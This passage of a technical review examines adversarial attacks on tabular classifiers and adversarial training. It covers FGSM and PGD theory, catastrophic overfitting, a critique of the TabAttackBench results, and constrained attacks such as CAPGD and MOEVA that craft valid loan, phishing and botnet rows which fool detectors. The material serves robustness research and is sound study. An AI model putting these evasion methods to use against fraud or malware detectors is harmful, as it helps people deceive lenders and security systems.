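Training can minimise this expression directly, without running an attack. The expression is also convex in the weights and bias, so it has no poor local minima. (The version printed in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper has the label outside the bracket, which gives the ε term the wrong sign for the negative class.)

The formula resembles L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep weights small. But the adversarial term is inside the exponential, so its effect on the weights depends on each row's margin. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the weights have an L1 norm of 10. For a row on the decision boundary, where the margin is 0, the loss rises at a rate of 0.073 per unit of additional norm. The rate is 0.012 for a margin of 3 and 0.0007 for a margin of 6. With L1 regularisation, the penalty rises at the same rate, λ, in all three cases.

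Goodfellow and colleagues therefore regard L1 regularisation as more pessimistic than adversarial training, since the L1 penalty never switches off. They also warn that adversarial training worsens underfitting, because an underfit model's margins are small and the adversarial penalty stays near full strength. In their digit network, adversarial training worked at an ε of 0.25, while an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer kept the training error above 5%. The contrast is less sharp for linear models. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) returned to logistic regression on handwritten 3s and 7s. With strong regularisation and a clean error of about 4%, the error under FGSM was 43% for an L1 penalty and 64% for an L2 penalty, so ordinary regularisation can provide some robustness.

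### Why smaller weights are not enough

Shrinking the weights is not a defence, even though the worst-case loss depends on their size. An attack can flip a row's prediction when ε exceeds m/‖w‖₁, and halving every weight and the bias halves both m and ‖w‖₁. In the loan example, the threshold goes from 0.55/11 to 0.275/5.5, so it stays at 0.05. Yet at a budget of 0.06 the worst-case loss falls from 0.750 to 0.721. The model is now less confident in its wrong answer, and that alone can lower the adversarial loss without making the model more robust.

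To raise the threshold, training has to change the weights relative to one another, and so change which features carry the decision. With two equally common classes, a unit of weight on a feature raises the average margin by half the gap between the feature's class means. It also gives the attacker an extra ε. As a rough rule, a feature is worth using only if its class means are more than 2ε apart. (The rule is rough because the loss is not a straight-line function of the margin.)

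With an ε of 0.1, the required gap of 2ε is a fifth of a standard deviation on standardised data. On min-max scaled data, an outlier can make the required gap absurdly large. In the unfiltered Lending Club table, 2ε of annual income is about 1.7 million dollars, so adversarial training at that budget would push a linear model's weight on income to zero.

### The possible price in accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple dataset whose most useful features are the ones a robust model must give up. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The dataset also has many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean slightly above zero when the label is +1 and slightly below zero when it is −1.

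Suppose there are 100 weak features, each with a mean of 0.3 times the label. Each has the right sign only 62% of the time. Their average has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. For a label of 1, an attacker with an ε of 0.6 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.3 to −0.3, which puts the mean of their average three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero. The same attacker can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.4, which does not change its sign.

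| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average of 100 weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Sign of the one strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this trade-off applies to every classifier on this data when ε is at least twice the weak features' mean. A classifier with a clean error rate of δ then has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and one of 96% limits it to 76%.

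The proof uses the fact that lowering all the weak features of a positive row by 0.6, when its strong feature is correct, makes it statistically identical to an unaltered negative row whose strong feature is wrong. Such unaltered rows make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with a 1% error rate can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It must therefore call at least four fifths of them negative, and it will call the same share of the altered positive rows negative too. Altered rows make up 95% of all rows, and the classifier is right on at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all rows.

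Tsipras and colleagues also prove that the training objective determines which classifier is learned. A linear classifier trained in the standard way gets more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while minimising the worst-case loss gives 95% on both for any ε below 1. The theorem requires the weak features to be slightly stronger than those in the table, with a mean of at least 0.4 when there are 100 of them.

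Researchers dispute whether real data behave like this. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered rows in this construction are not proper adversarial examples. The numbers above support the objection. After the attack, the weak features of a typical positive row favour the negative class so heavily that, even counting the strong feature, the odds are more than three million to one that the row is negative. Anyone who knew the data but not about the attacker would call it negative. But the objection is weaker for many tables, because their labels are facts about the world that altering a row does not change. For example, forging a loan application does not make a borrower more likely to repay.

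*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification, because the classes in standard image sets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. That argument seems hard to apply to credit data, where two applicants with nearly identical rows can have different outcomes.

The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the amount of training data and the size of the model. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved clean accuracy on digits with few training examples, but reduced it as the training set grew. Mądry and colleagues found that a small network trained against PGD could end up predicting one class for every input, although the same network was accurate after standard training.

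### What the objective does not promise

A low worst-case loss at one budget does not predict the loss at larger budgets. In the construction above, the strong feature keeps accuracy at 95% up to an ε of 1. Just beyond that, the attacker can reverse the feature's sign on every row, and accuracy drops to zero. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real network, where the accuracy of a digit classifier trained at an ε of 0.3 dropped sharply just above that value.

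Protection under one norm does not guarantee protection under another, because different attack budgets can favour opposite models. An L-infinity attacker can move every feature at once, so a linear model's vulnerability depends on the sum of its absolute weights, and a few strong features can be safer than many weak ones. Malware detectors often face a different attacker. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) studies one who may change at most k of about 1.46 million yes-or-no features of an Android app. Against a linear model, this attacker changes the features with the largest weights, so the defender benefits from spreading the weight evenly, as Sec-SVM, an earlier defence described in the paper, does.

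The objective also treats the original label as correct everywhere in the box. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy against every change within an ε of 0.4. They altered digits within that budget so that people would read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand, because it had been trained to keep its original answer even where the right answer had changed.

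The same problem arises in tabular data whenever a change can be genuine. An applicant who really earns more and pays off debt may become a good risk, yet adversarial training teaches the model to keep rejecting any such applicant whose changes fall within the budget. A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always respects the true classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

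Finally, adversarial training protects only against what its inner attack can find. Rajhans and Khawarev found that PGD with steps of 0.01 was weaker than FGSM on standardised network data, and overtook it only when the steps reached 0.05. Ten steps of 0.01 move a feature by at most 0.1, so a defender who used that attack with an ε of 0.3 would be training against a much smaller budget than stated. Rajhans and Khawarev recommend a step of ε divided by the number of steps. With a random start, twice that is safer, as the previous section explains. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning sometimes gave no improvement over an undefended model, particularly with the weaker of two inner attacks.

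### How single-step training fails

FGSM takes the least computation of the inner attacks, but a model can learn to resist it without becoming robust to other attacks. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that a flexible network can make its loss on FGSM examples small either by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface near the data so that the gradient points in a useless direction. A low training loss doesn't show which has happened, because the weights control both the model's predictions and the attack's direction.

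The two-feature model from the previous section, with a margin of 0.1 + 2uv, shows the loophole. At the row (0.1, 0.1) with an ε of 0.3, the ordinary loss is 0.635. FGSM moves the row to a point where the loss is only 0.607, so the model trains on an easier example than the original row. The worst-case loss is 0.724, at a point the model misclassifies.

Real networks do this abruptly. Wong and colleagues trained an image classifier on FGSM examples and got 85% clean accuracy but 0.00% PGD accuracy, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* followed one such run, in which PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23 while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. At the same time, the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point fell from 0.95 to 0.05. A cosine of 1 means the gradients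 point the same way, so the loss had gone from almost linear within the budget to highly curved.

The same work reproduced the failure even in a network with one layer and four filters, and traced it to a single filter that amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero restored most of the lost linearity.

Starting FGSM from a random point helps, but only up to a certain budget. Wong and colleagues reached a PGD accuracy of 46% this way at an ε of 8/255. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* found that the random start worked up to 9/255, but that PGD accuracy fell to 0% at 10/255. It also found that a slightly shorter FGSM step without a random start worked equally well, which suggests that the random start helps mainly by making the changes to the input smaller. The paper's own remedy, GradAlign, penalises differences in gradient direction within the budget. It prevented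 the collapse but made training about three times slower than with FGSM. Two-step PGD training can also collapse, though at larger budgets.

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that the problem persists on images and offers ways around it that need less compute. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded an FGSM-trained network whose accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan then moved step by step from a still-robust running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. Along this path, robustness fell by about 70% while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, so the loss does almost nothing to push the weights back. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes another explanation, in which the network overfits to the attack's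 pattern as a backdoored model does to a planted trigger.

Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on held-out data drops. It prevented collapse in every run with a modified training method, but it does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that FGSM training was much more stable when fine-tuning a pretrained image model than when training from scratch, at least for moderate budgets.

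With such safeguards, single-step training can come close to PGD training. In Pan and Yao's comparison of over twenty fast methods, the single-step method LIET kept 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, after 2,605 seconds of training. The best PGD-trained model kept 50.49% after 7,027 seconds. Pan and Yao saved the version of each model that did best against ten-step PGD during training, so their final figures would not show a late collapse.

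On tabular data, the risk of collapse depends on the model. Logistic regression cannot collapse in this way, because FGSM finds its true worst case. The loss surface of a multilayer perceptron or a transformer can curve, and the large budgets common in tabular studies leave more room for that curvature. Attacking the trained model with PGD can reveal the collapse, but a short run can miss it. In Pan's collapsing network, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the model. A gap between FGSM and PGD results can also have causes other than adversarial training, since Scholten found one in TabPFN without it.

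## Attack experiments in which every feature may move

The simplest attack experiments on tables let the attacker change every column, even those no one could change in reality. TabAttackBench, by He and colleagues, ran such experiments on eleven datasets. Modest numerical changes flipped most of the undefended models' predictions. Several of the paper's other conclusions are less secure because they depend on how the benchmark counts successes, sets up the attacks and encodes categories.

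### The set-up

Three of the datasets mix numerical and categorical features: Adult, COMPAS (criminal justice) and Electricity. The other eight are purely numerical and range from 5 features (phoneme, a speech dataset) to 50 (MiniBooNE, a particle-physics dataset). He et al. min-max scaled the numerical features, one-hot encoded the categorical ones and set aside a fifth of each dataset to attack. They trained 44 models, four on each dataset (logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron and two transformers).

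Every model trained for 20 passes through the data in batches of 512 rows. BreastCancer has only 398 training rows, so each pass was a single update and training stopped after about 20 updates. Results for such lightly trained models may not carry over to tuned models.

The experiments ran FGSM, BIM and PGD against each model at L-infinity budgets from 0.01 to 1. Two other attacks look for the smallest L2 change that flips the prediction. DeepFool approximates the decision boundary as flat, steps just past that approximation, and repeats until the class changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for failing to flip the class. Gaussian noise, which uses no gradient, served as the baseline.

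He and colleagues report averages over five runs, but they fixed the random seed. On BreastCancer, every success rate corresponds to a whole number of the 114 test rows, even for PGD, which starts from random points. The five runs therefore appear to have been identical, and if so, the averages don't measure how much the results vary by chance.

### Success rates at a budget of 0.3

The table compares FGSM with PGD on five of the datasets. The success rate He and colleagues report includes rows the model already misclassified, so the ε = 0 column shows the clean error rate. The two "correct rows only" columns exclude those rows, using the conversion from the first section. The last column gives the budget at which FGSM did best.

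| Dataset and model | ε = 0 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | PGD, ε = 0.3 | FGSM, correct rows only | PGD, correct rows only | Best FGSM budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.3 |
| Adult, multilayer perceptron | 17% | 30% | 29% | 16% | 15% | 1 |
| Adult, FT-Transformer | 20% | 90% | 87% | 87% | 84% | 0.3 |
| Higgs, logistic regression | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |
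| Higgs, multilayer perceptron | 28% | 87% | 99% | 82% | 98% | 0.07 |
| Higgs, FT-Transformer | 27% | 88% | 99% | 83% | 99% | 0.07 |
| phoneme, logistic regression | 29% | 66% | 54% | 52% | 36% | 0.5 |
| phoneme, multilayer perceptron | 21% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0.3 |
| phoneme, FT-Transformer | 20% | 56% | 80% | 45% | 74% | 1 |
| BreastCancer, logistic regression | 6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.3 |
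| BreastCancer, FT-Transformer | 3% | 35% | 56% | 33% | 55% | 0.3 |
| jm1, logistic regression | 19% | 96% | 95% | 95% | 94% | 0.5 |

The conversion matters most where attacks mostly fail. For the multilayer perceptron on Adult, more than half of FGSM's 30% consists of rows that the model already misclassified before the attack. On jm1, a table of software modules, noise and C&W each score 19.25% against logistic regression. This equals the model's clean error rate, so neither attack reduced its accuracy.

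For FGSM, the best budget was 0.3 for 23 of the 44 models, 0.1 or less for 14, and more than 0.3 for 7. He and colleagues therefore adopted 0.3 as the standard budget for FGSM, BIM and PGD. But they tested nothing between 0.1 and 0.3, so a curve that levels off at 0.3 on their grid could have levelled off at 0.12. An attacker trying to hide the change would care a great deal whether it was 12% or 30% of a feature's range.

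### FGSM beside PGD

The logistic regression results agree with the theory on all eleven datasets. FGSM and BIM have the same success rate to four decimal places, while PGD matches them on six datasets and does worse on five. The largest gap is on phoneme, where FGSM and BIM succeed 66% of the time and PGD 54%.

PGD fell short because its steps were short. At the stated step size of ε/10, one run has on average only 75% of FGSM's effect on a linear model. The real steps may have been somewhat longer. He and colleagues elsewhere give BIM's default step as 0.2, and this value and their DeepFool settings match the defaults of Foolbox, an open-source library of attacks. If they also used Foolbox's defaults for PGD, it took 40 steps of ε/30, which would raise the average effect to 89%.

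The distances that PGD covered fit the Foolbox default better than the stated settings. If every feature has room to move, PGD's average L2 distance on a linear model should be about 81% of FGSM's under the stated settings and about 91% under the default. On the phoneme dataset it was 92%. Clipping the random starts to the 0-1 range also raises the figure, so this doesn't prove that the default was used. Under either setting, a well-configured PGD would achieve more than the benchmark shows.

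Neither attack is reliably stronger on the neural models. Against the FT-Transformer, PGD did much better than FGSM on phoneme, but on COMPAS it reached only 77% while FGSM reached nearly 100%. An attacker could run both and keep whichever worked, so the higher figure is the better estimate of how vulnerable the model is, and even that may be too low.

He and colleagues describe the FGSM, BIM and PGD curves as nearly identical on Higgs, house_16H (a finance dataset), phoneme and MiniBooNE. Much of this agreement is a ceiling effect. At a budget of 0.3, FGSM left more than 95% of rows misclassified for 29 of the 44 models, so PGD could hardly improve on it. Where FGSM was further from the ceiling, the attacks often differed, including on phoneme. The similar curves are therefore weak evidence that single-step attacks work as well as multi-step ones on tabular data.

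### Curves that fall as the budget grows

BIM's success rate against the FT-Transformer fell at large budgets on five datasets. On BreastCancer it dropped from about 35% to nearly zero, and on MiniBooNE from 100% to about 40%.

A larger attack budget cannot make a model safer, because the box for a budget of 1 contains the box for 0.1 and every adversarial row in it. If the attack's success rate falls as the budget grows, the attack is therefore missing adversarial rows that exist.

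He and colleagues confirmed this by cutting BIM's step from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubling the number of steps to 20. Attack success then stayed high at every budget, and they attribute the original fall to overshooting. The experiment shows that a badly tuned BIM can make an FT-Transformer look robust when it isn't, so it seems wrong to conclude from it, as they do, that FT-Transformers have "unique adversarial robustness characteristics".

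The same problem may affect the standard budget of 0.3. On BreastCancer, BIM made the FT-Transformer misclassify only 23% of rows, compared with 35% for FGSM, 56% for PGD and 54% for C&W. Testing with BIM alone would have overestimated this model's robustness, since BIM caused less than half as many errors as PGD.

### The sharp threshold on jm1

On jm1, attack success jumps from the clean error rate to nearly 100% over a small range of budgets, probably because the models had learned very little. About 19% of the modules in jm1 are defective, so labeling every module non-defective would give about 81% accuracy, and all four models are between 80.7% and 81.1% accurate.

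If a linear model gives nearly every row the same answer with nearly the same margin, nearly all the rows flip at about the same budget. Min-max scaling makes this more likely when a column has a few huge values, because it squeezes the column's other values together near zero.

FGSM's average L2 distance on the jm1 logistic regression is consistent with such bunching. It was 0.69, but would have been 1.37 if all 21 features had moved by 0.3. Values already close to zero cannot go much lower, so clipping cancelled much of the perturbation.

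Random noise was also unusually effective on jm1. With noise added, the multilayer perceptron misclassified 66% of rows, the highest rate for noise in the benchmark. The decision boundary evidently lay so close to the data that random changes were often enough to cross it, without a gradient to guide them.

### Which model is easiest to attack?

He and colleagues conclude that logistic regression is consistently the most vulnerable model on numerical datasets. Their list of best budgets does little to support this. FGSM did not peak at a smaller budget for logistic regression than for the multilayer perceptron on any of the eight numerical datasets, and it peaked at a larger one on three of them (house_16H, jm1 and phoneme). On phoneme, at a budget of 0.3, FGSM made the perceptron misclassify every row but made logistic regression misclassify only 66%. Logistic regression may still be more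 vulnerable at smaller budgets, since the best budget shows only where the attack's success peaks.

They also find that transformers resist attack better than the two simpler models, especially on Adult. In the table above, however, FGSM at 0.3 made the FT-Transformer misclassify 90% of Adult rows and the multilayer perceptron only 30%.

Logistic regression is much easier to attack on Adult than the three neural models, but the encoding of categories may explain most of the difference. FGSM changed about two fifths of Adult's 99 one-hot columns when attacking logistic regression, and at most 1% of them when attacking the neural models.

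FGSM moves every feature whose gradient is not exactly zero, unless the feature is already at the edge of its range. One-hot columns are always at an edge, which explains why FGSM left many of them unchanged even on logistic regression, but not why nearly all 99 did not change on the neural models. The more likely explanation is that the neural models convert each group of one-hot columns back into a category and look up a stored vector for it, which gives no gradient with respect to the columns.

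If so, the attacker had 105 useful columns against logistic regression and only the 6 numerical ones against the neural models. The neural models might be much less robust than these results indicate against a search attack that swapped whole categories. The logistic regression figures instead understate robustness, because the attack reached 100% success partly by creating impossible records, such as a person coded as 0.7 married and 0.3 divorced.

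### Why PGD alters half of the one-hot columns

Unlike FGSM and BIM, PGD changes about half of the one-hot columns on every model. He and colleagues attribute this to its projection step, which they consider "uniquely suited to navigating the discrete one-hot space". But BIM uses the same projection and changes almost none of these columns on the neural models.

PGD differs from BIM in its random start, which Foolbox turns on by default for PGD and off for BIM. If a one-hot column holds 0, the random change is negative half of the time, and clipping to the 0-1 range returns the value to 0. The other half of the time, the change is positive and remains. If the column holds 1, clipping removes the positive changes instead. A random start followed by clipping therefore alters half of the one-hot columns, and later steps don't change them if their gradient is zero.

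If this explanation is right, PGD should alter as many columns as FGSM does, plus half of the one-hot columns. This prediction is almost exact for the multilayer perceptron.

| Dataset | Columns altered by FGSM | Predicted for PGD | Observed for PGD | Observed for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5.0% | 52.1% | 51.8% | 52.3% |
| COMPAS | 11.5% | 54.6% | 54.6% | 54.3% |
| Electricity | 49.9% | 74.9% | 74.9% | 74.7% |

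Noise alters the same share of columns as PGD, although it has no projection step and no gradient.

The distances also fit. A change uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.3 has a mean square of 0.03, so random changes to half of Adult's 99 one-hot columns add about 1.49 to the squared distance. FGSM's changes to the numerical columns add about 0.40. The square root of the sum is 1.37, close to the 1.33 observed for PGD. If the gradient had pushed those one-hot columns to the edge of the box, the distance would have been about 2.2.

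These random changes probably had no effect on the neural models' predictions. At a budget of 0.3, a 1 can fall only to 0.7 and a 0 can rise only to 0.3, so the largest value in each group stays where it was. A model that looks up the category with the largest value would still use the same category.

### How visible the changes are

He and colleagues also measured how much an attack alters a row, using four measures from their 2024 study of imperceptibility. Sparsity is the share of features changed, and proximity is the L2 distance. Deviation is the share of altered rows that are statistical outliers. Sensitivity is the sum of the changes after each is divided by the feature's standard deviation.

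FGSM, BIM and PGD changed between 80% and 100% of the features on the numerical datasets, as expected of attacks that follow only the sign of the gradient. DeepFool changed a smaller share on some datasets, probably because it left misclassified rows alone and changed nearly every feature in the others. For logistic regression on the red-wine dataset, it changed 71.9% of the features, close to the model's clean accuracy of 72.2%. The two figures are 93.6% and 93.9% on BreastCancer, and 77.0% and 77.2% on MiniBooNE.

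DeepFool's changes are much smaller, however. On the white-wine dataset, both FGSM at 0.3 and DeepFool left the multilayer perceptron wrong on every row. The average L2 distance was 0.87 for FGSM and 0.13 for DeepFool, or about 0.17 for DeepFool counting only the rows the model originally classified correctly. FGSM uses its whole budget on every row, even when a smaller change would be enough, so its distance mainly reflects the budget the experimenter chose.

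This also undermines the finding that L-infinity attacks need "substantially lower epsilon values" than L2 attacks on the wine data. The two epsilons are in different units. With 11 features, an L-infinity budget of 0.3 permits an L2 distance of up to 0.995, about the same as an L2 budget of 1.

The distances and outlier rates in the article come from more than one budget. The L2 distance of 4.42 that He and colleagues mention for PGD on Adult must come from a budget larger than 0.3, because 105 columns that each move by at most 0.3 give a distance of at most 3.07. In the article's full results at 0.3, the largest distance for any attack on Adult is 1.96.

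The choice of budget also changes the outlier rates. An altered row counts as an outlier if its Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the data exceeds a statistical cutoff. This distance accounts for how features vary together, so an ordinary income and an ordinary age can still make an unusual pair. He and colleagues describe outlier rates near 100% for FGSM, BIM and PGD on every Adult model. At a budget of 0.3, that description holds for logistic regression, but the multilayer perceptron's rate was 73% under FGSM and 39% under PGD. On COMPAS, the rate at the same budget was at least 99% for every model.

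Unaltered rows can also be outliers. C&W made no measurable change to the rows for the multilayer perceptron on Adult, yet 16% of them counted as outliers. The 39% under PGD is therefore about 23 percentage points above the rate for unaltered rows. A lender who rejected every outlier would catch some of these attacks but also turn away about one honest applicant in six.

The reported sensitivity figures do not fit the definition of sensitivity. A feature scaled to between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so moving one feature by 0.3 adds at least 0.6 to the total sensitivity. FGSM changed nearly all 28 Higgs features, yet the reported sensitivity is 0.18. The combined "imperceptibility score" deserves little weight because it includes this measure.

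Both the benchmark and the 2024 study report a trade-off between an attack's success and its subtlety. In the benchmark, the correlations between success and the measures of visibility average between 0.17 and 0.27 for FGSM, BIM, PGD and C&W. These correlations are weak for a sample of 44 models, and many of the success rates are close to 100%, which leaves little variation to explain. For DeepFool, the average correlation is −0.24. A model whose boundary lies close to the data is easy to fool with small changes, so an attack on it can be both successful and subtle.

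### From a flipped output to a real application

He and colleagues illustrate the threat with a row from German Credit, a table of loan applicants. The attack lengthens the loan from 24 to 31.3 months, raises the amount from 2,384 to 4,606 marks and lowers the applicant's age from 64 to 58.6. The model's prediction changes from "no default" to "default". They call such changes "minor yet realistic".

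They are hard to regard that way. The loan has almost doubled, and an applicant cannot become five years younger. The larger loan may also carry a higher risk of default, in which case the new prediction could be right. The changed prediction also harms the applicant, who would have no reason to seek it.

The 2024 study judged altered rows by three criteria in addition to the four measures above: whether features that cannot change stay fixed, whether values stay within practical limits, and whether related features remain consistent with one another. The benchmark omits these three, so its success rates measure how sensitive the trained models are. For most of the 44 models, moving each feature by up to 30% of its range is enough to change nearly every prediction. The rates do not establish that a borrower could submit any of the successful rows, because the attacks were not restricted to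 feasible ones.

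## Attack experiments in which the altered row must stay valid

An attack that changes every column freely usually produces a row that could not exist. If only valid rows count as successes, plain PGD flips almost no predictions. Attacks designed to keep rows valid still flip many predictions on phishing, credit and hospital data. On botnet traffic data, several gradient attacks failed completely, but a genetic search made one of the models misclassify every row.

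### Four kinds of rule

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, reviewed the validity constraints that occur in security and finance tables and wrote a small formal language for them. There are four kinds:

- **Fixed features.** The attacker cannot change these at all. LCLD, a version of the Lending Club table, has 47 columns after encoding, and 19 are fixed because the lender controls them. CTU, a table of traffic from a university network, has 756 columns, of which 324 are fixed.
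- **Ranges.** In LCLD, each value must stay between the lowest and highest values in the training data. In CTU, a botnet operator can add connections but cannot remove any, so the original number is a lower limit.
- **Types.** A loan runs for 36 or 60 months and nothing in between, and a web address has a whole number of characters.
- **Relations between features.** In URL, a table of phishing and legitimate addresses, the hostname cannot be longer than the whole address, and an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. In CTU, the number of bytes divided by the number of packets cannot exceed 1,500.

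LCLD also contains an exact formula. If L is the loan amount, R the monthly interest rate and T the number of months, the monthly instalment must equal

L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14 dollars. An attack that raises the loan to 11,000 dollars must also raise the instalment to 365.36 dollars, or the row becomes invalid.

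### Why plain PGD fails

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues attacked neural networks trained on LCLD and CTU. Their own attacks were CPGD, which uses gradients, and MOEVA, which uses genetic search. The table gives the share of attacked rows for which each attack produced an altered row that satisfied the rules, one that the model misclassified, or one that met both conditions.

| Attack | LCLD: obeys rules | LCLD: fools model | LCLD: both | CTU: obeys rules | CTU: fools model | CTU: both |
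|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 22.2% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PGD, then solver | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CPGD | 61.7% | 22.0% | 9.9% | 0% | 17.6% | 0% |
| MOEVA | 100% | 99.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On CTU, PGD fooled the network on every row, but none of the altered rows were valid. The researchers then passed PGD's output to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. The solver made every CTU row valid, but the network then classified all of them correctly. Repairing the rows after the attack therefore failed, at least with a general-purpose solver.

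### Putting the rules into the loss

CPGD, or constrained PGD, makes validity part of the attacker's objective. It maximises

loss(x + δ, y) − (sum of the penalties at x + δ)

Each rule has a penalty that is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. If the rule is that *a* must equal *b*, the penalty is the absolute difference between them, and if *a* must not exceed *b*, it is max(0, *a* − *b*). When two rules must both hold, the combined penalty is the sum of their penalties. When at least one must hold, it is the smaller of the two.

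For example, one LCLD rule requires a term of 36 or 60 months and no more open accounts than total accounts. The penalty is

min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

A row with a term of 40 months, 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 4 + 2 = 6. The attack uses the penalty's gradient to shorten the term, reduce the number of open accounts or raise the total.

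This design has two weaknesses. First, the penalty doesn't rule out violations. If a small violation raises the model's loss by more than it raises the penalty, CPGD will break the rule, and the row becomes useless as an attack. Second, the penalty for a type rule increases between valid values. As the value moves from 36 to 60 months, the penalty climbs to 12 at the halfway point before falling again, so small steps tend to end up back at 36.

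### CAPGD

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues redesigned the attack as CAPGD, or constrained adaptive PGD. It differs from CPGD in four ways:

- **Adaptive steps.** The attack uses Auto-PGD's rule, which starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls.
- **Momentum.** Each move combines three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous move.
- **Two starting points.** The attack runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget.
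- **Repair at every step.** Whenever a rule sets a feature equal to a formula, as with the loan instalment, the attack recalculates that feature. The repair does not fix broken inequalities.

They tested it on URL, LCLD, CTU and WiDS, a table of intensive-care patients with 30 relation rules. On each table they trained five kinds of neural network: two transformers, TabTransformer and TabNet; RLN, which tunes a separate regularisation strength for each weight; STG, which learns which features to use; and VIME, which first learns from the data without labels. The L2 budget was 0.5.

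In these experiments, only rows from the critical class, such as phishing addresses, were attacked, and an altered row that was invalid counted as a failed attack. The table shows accuracy on that class for 12 of the 20 models. CAA, described below, combines CAPGD with MOEVA.

| Table and model | Clean | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
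| URL, VIME | 92.5% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% | 49.5% |
| URL, STG | 93.3% | 93.3% | 72.6% | 58.2% | 58.0% |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| WiDS, TabTransformer | 75.5% | 75.2% | 48.0% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| CTU, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
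| CTU, RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| CTU, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CPGD flipped about 2% of the phishing addresses in URL that TabTransformer had classified correctly, and CAPGD flipped 88%. On LCLD, CPGD flipped no predictions for any of the five models, while CAPGD flipped nearly every rejected loan that RLN had classified correctly.

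LowProFool, which He et al. describe as a version of DeepFool with a weighted norm, did even worse than CPGD. Across all 20 models, it succeeded on 3 rows, compared with 132 for CPGD. CAPGD succeeded on all of those rows and on 6,597 others. LowProFool has no mechanism for categories or relations, and *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019), which introduced it, acknowledges that gradient methods like it have limits on discrete features.

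### Why CPGD did so badly

The gap between CPGD and CAPGD probably has less to do with validity than it seems. CPGD divides its run into seven phases on a fixed schedule and makes its steps ten times shorter in each new phase. Simonetto and colleagues ran it for only ten iterations, so by their formula each phase lasts a single iteration and the steps are ε/10, ε/100, ε/1,000 and so on.

Together these steps add up to about 0.11ε. If the attack scales each gradient to unit length, as is usual under an L2 budget, CPGD could move a row a distance of only about 0.056, when the budget allows 0.5. The schedule is less restrictive in a run of 1,000 iterations, where the first 142 steps would each have length ε/10, for a total several times the budget. A fair test of the penalty method would let CPGD move a row as far as CAPGD can.

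The researchers also removed parts of CAPGD one at a time. The table shows robust accuracy, so higher numbers mean a weaker attack.

| Table and model | Full CAPGD | No adaptive steps | No repair | No random start | No start at original row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 10.9% | 34.6% | 10.9% | 12.6% | 11.8% |
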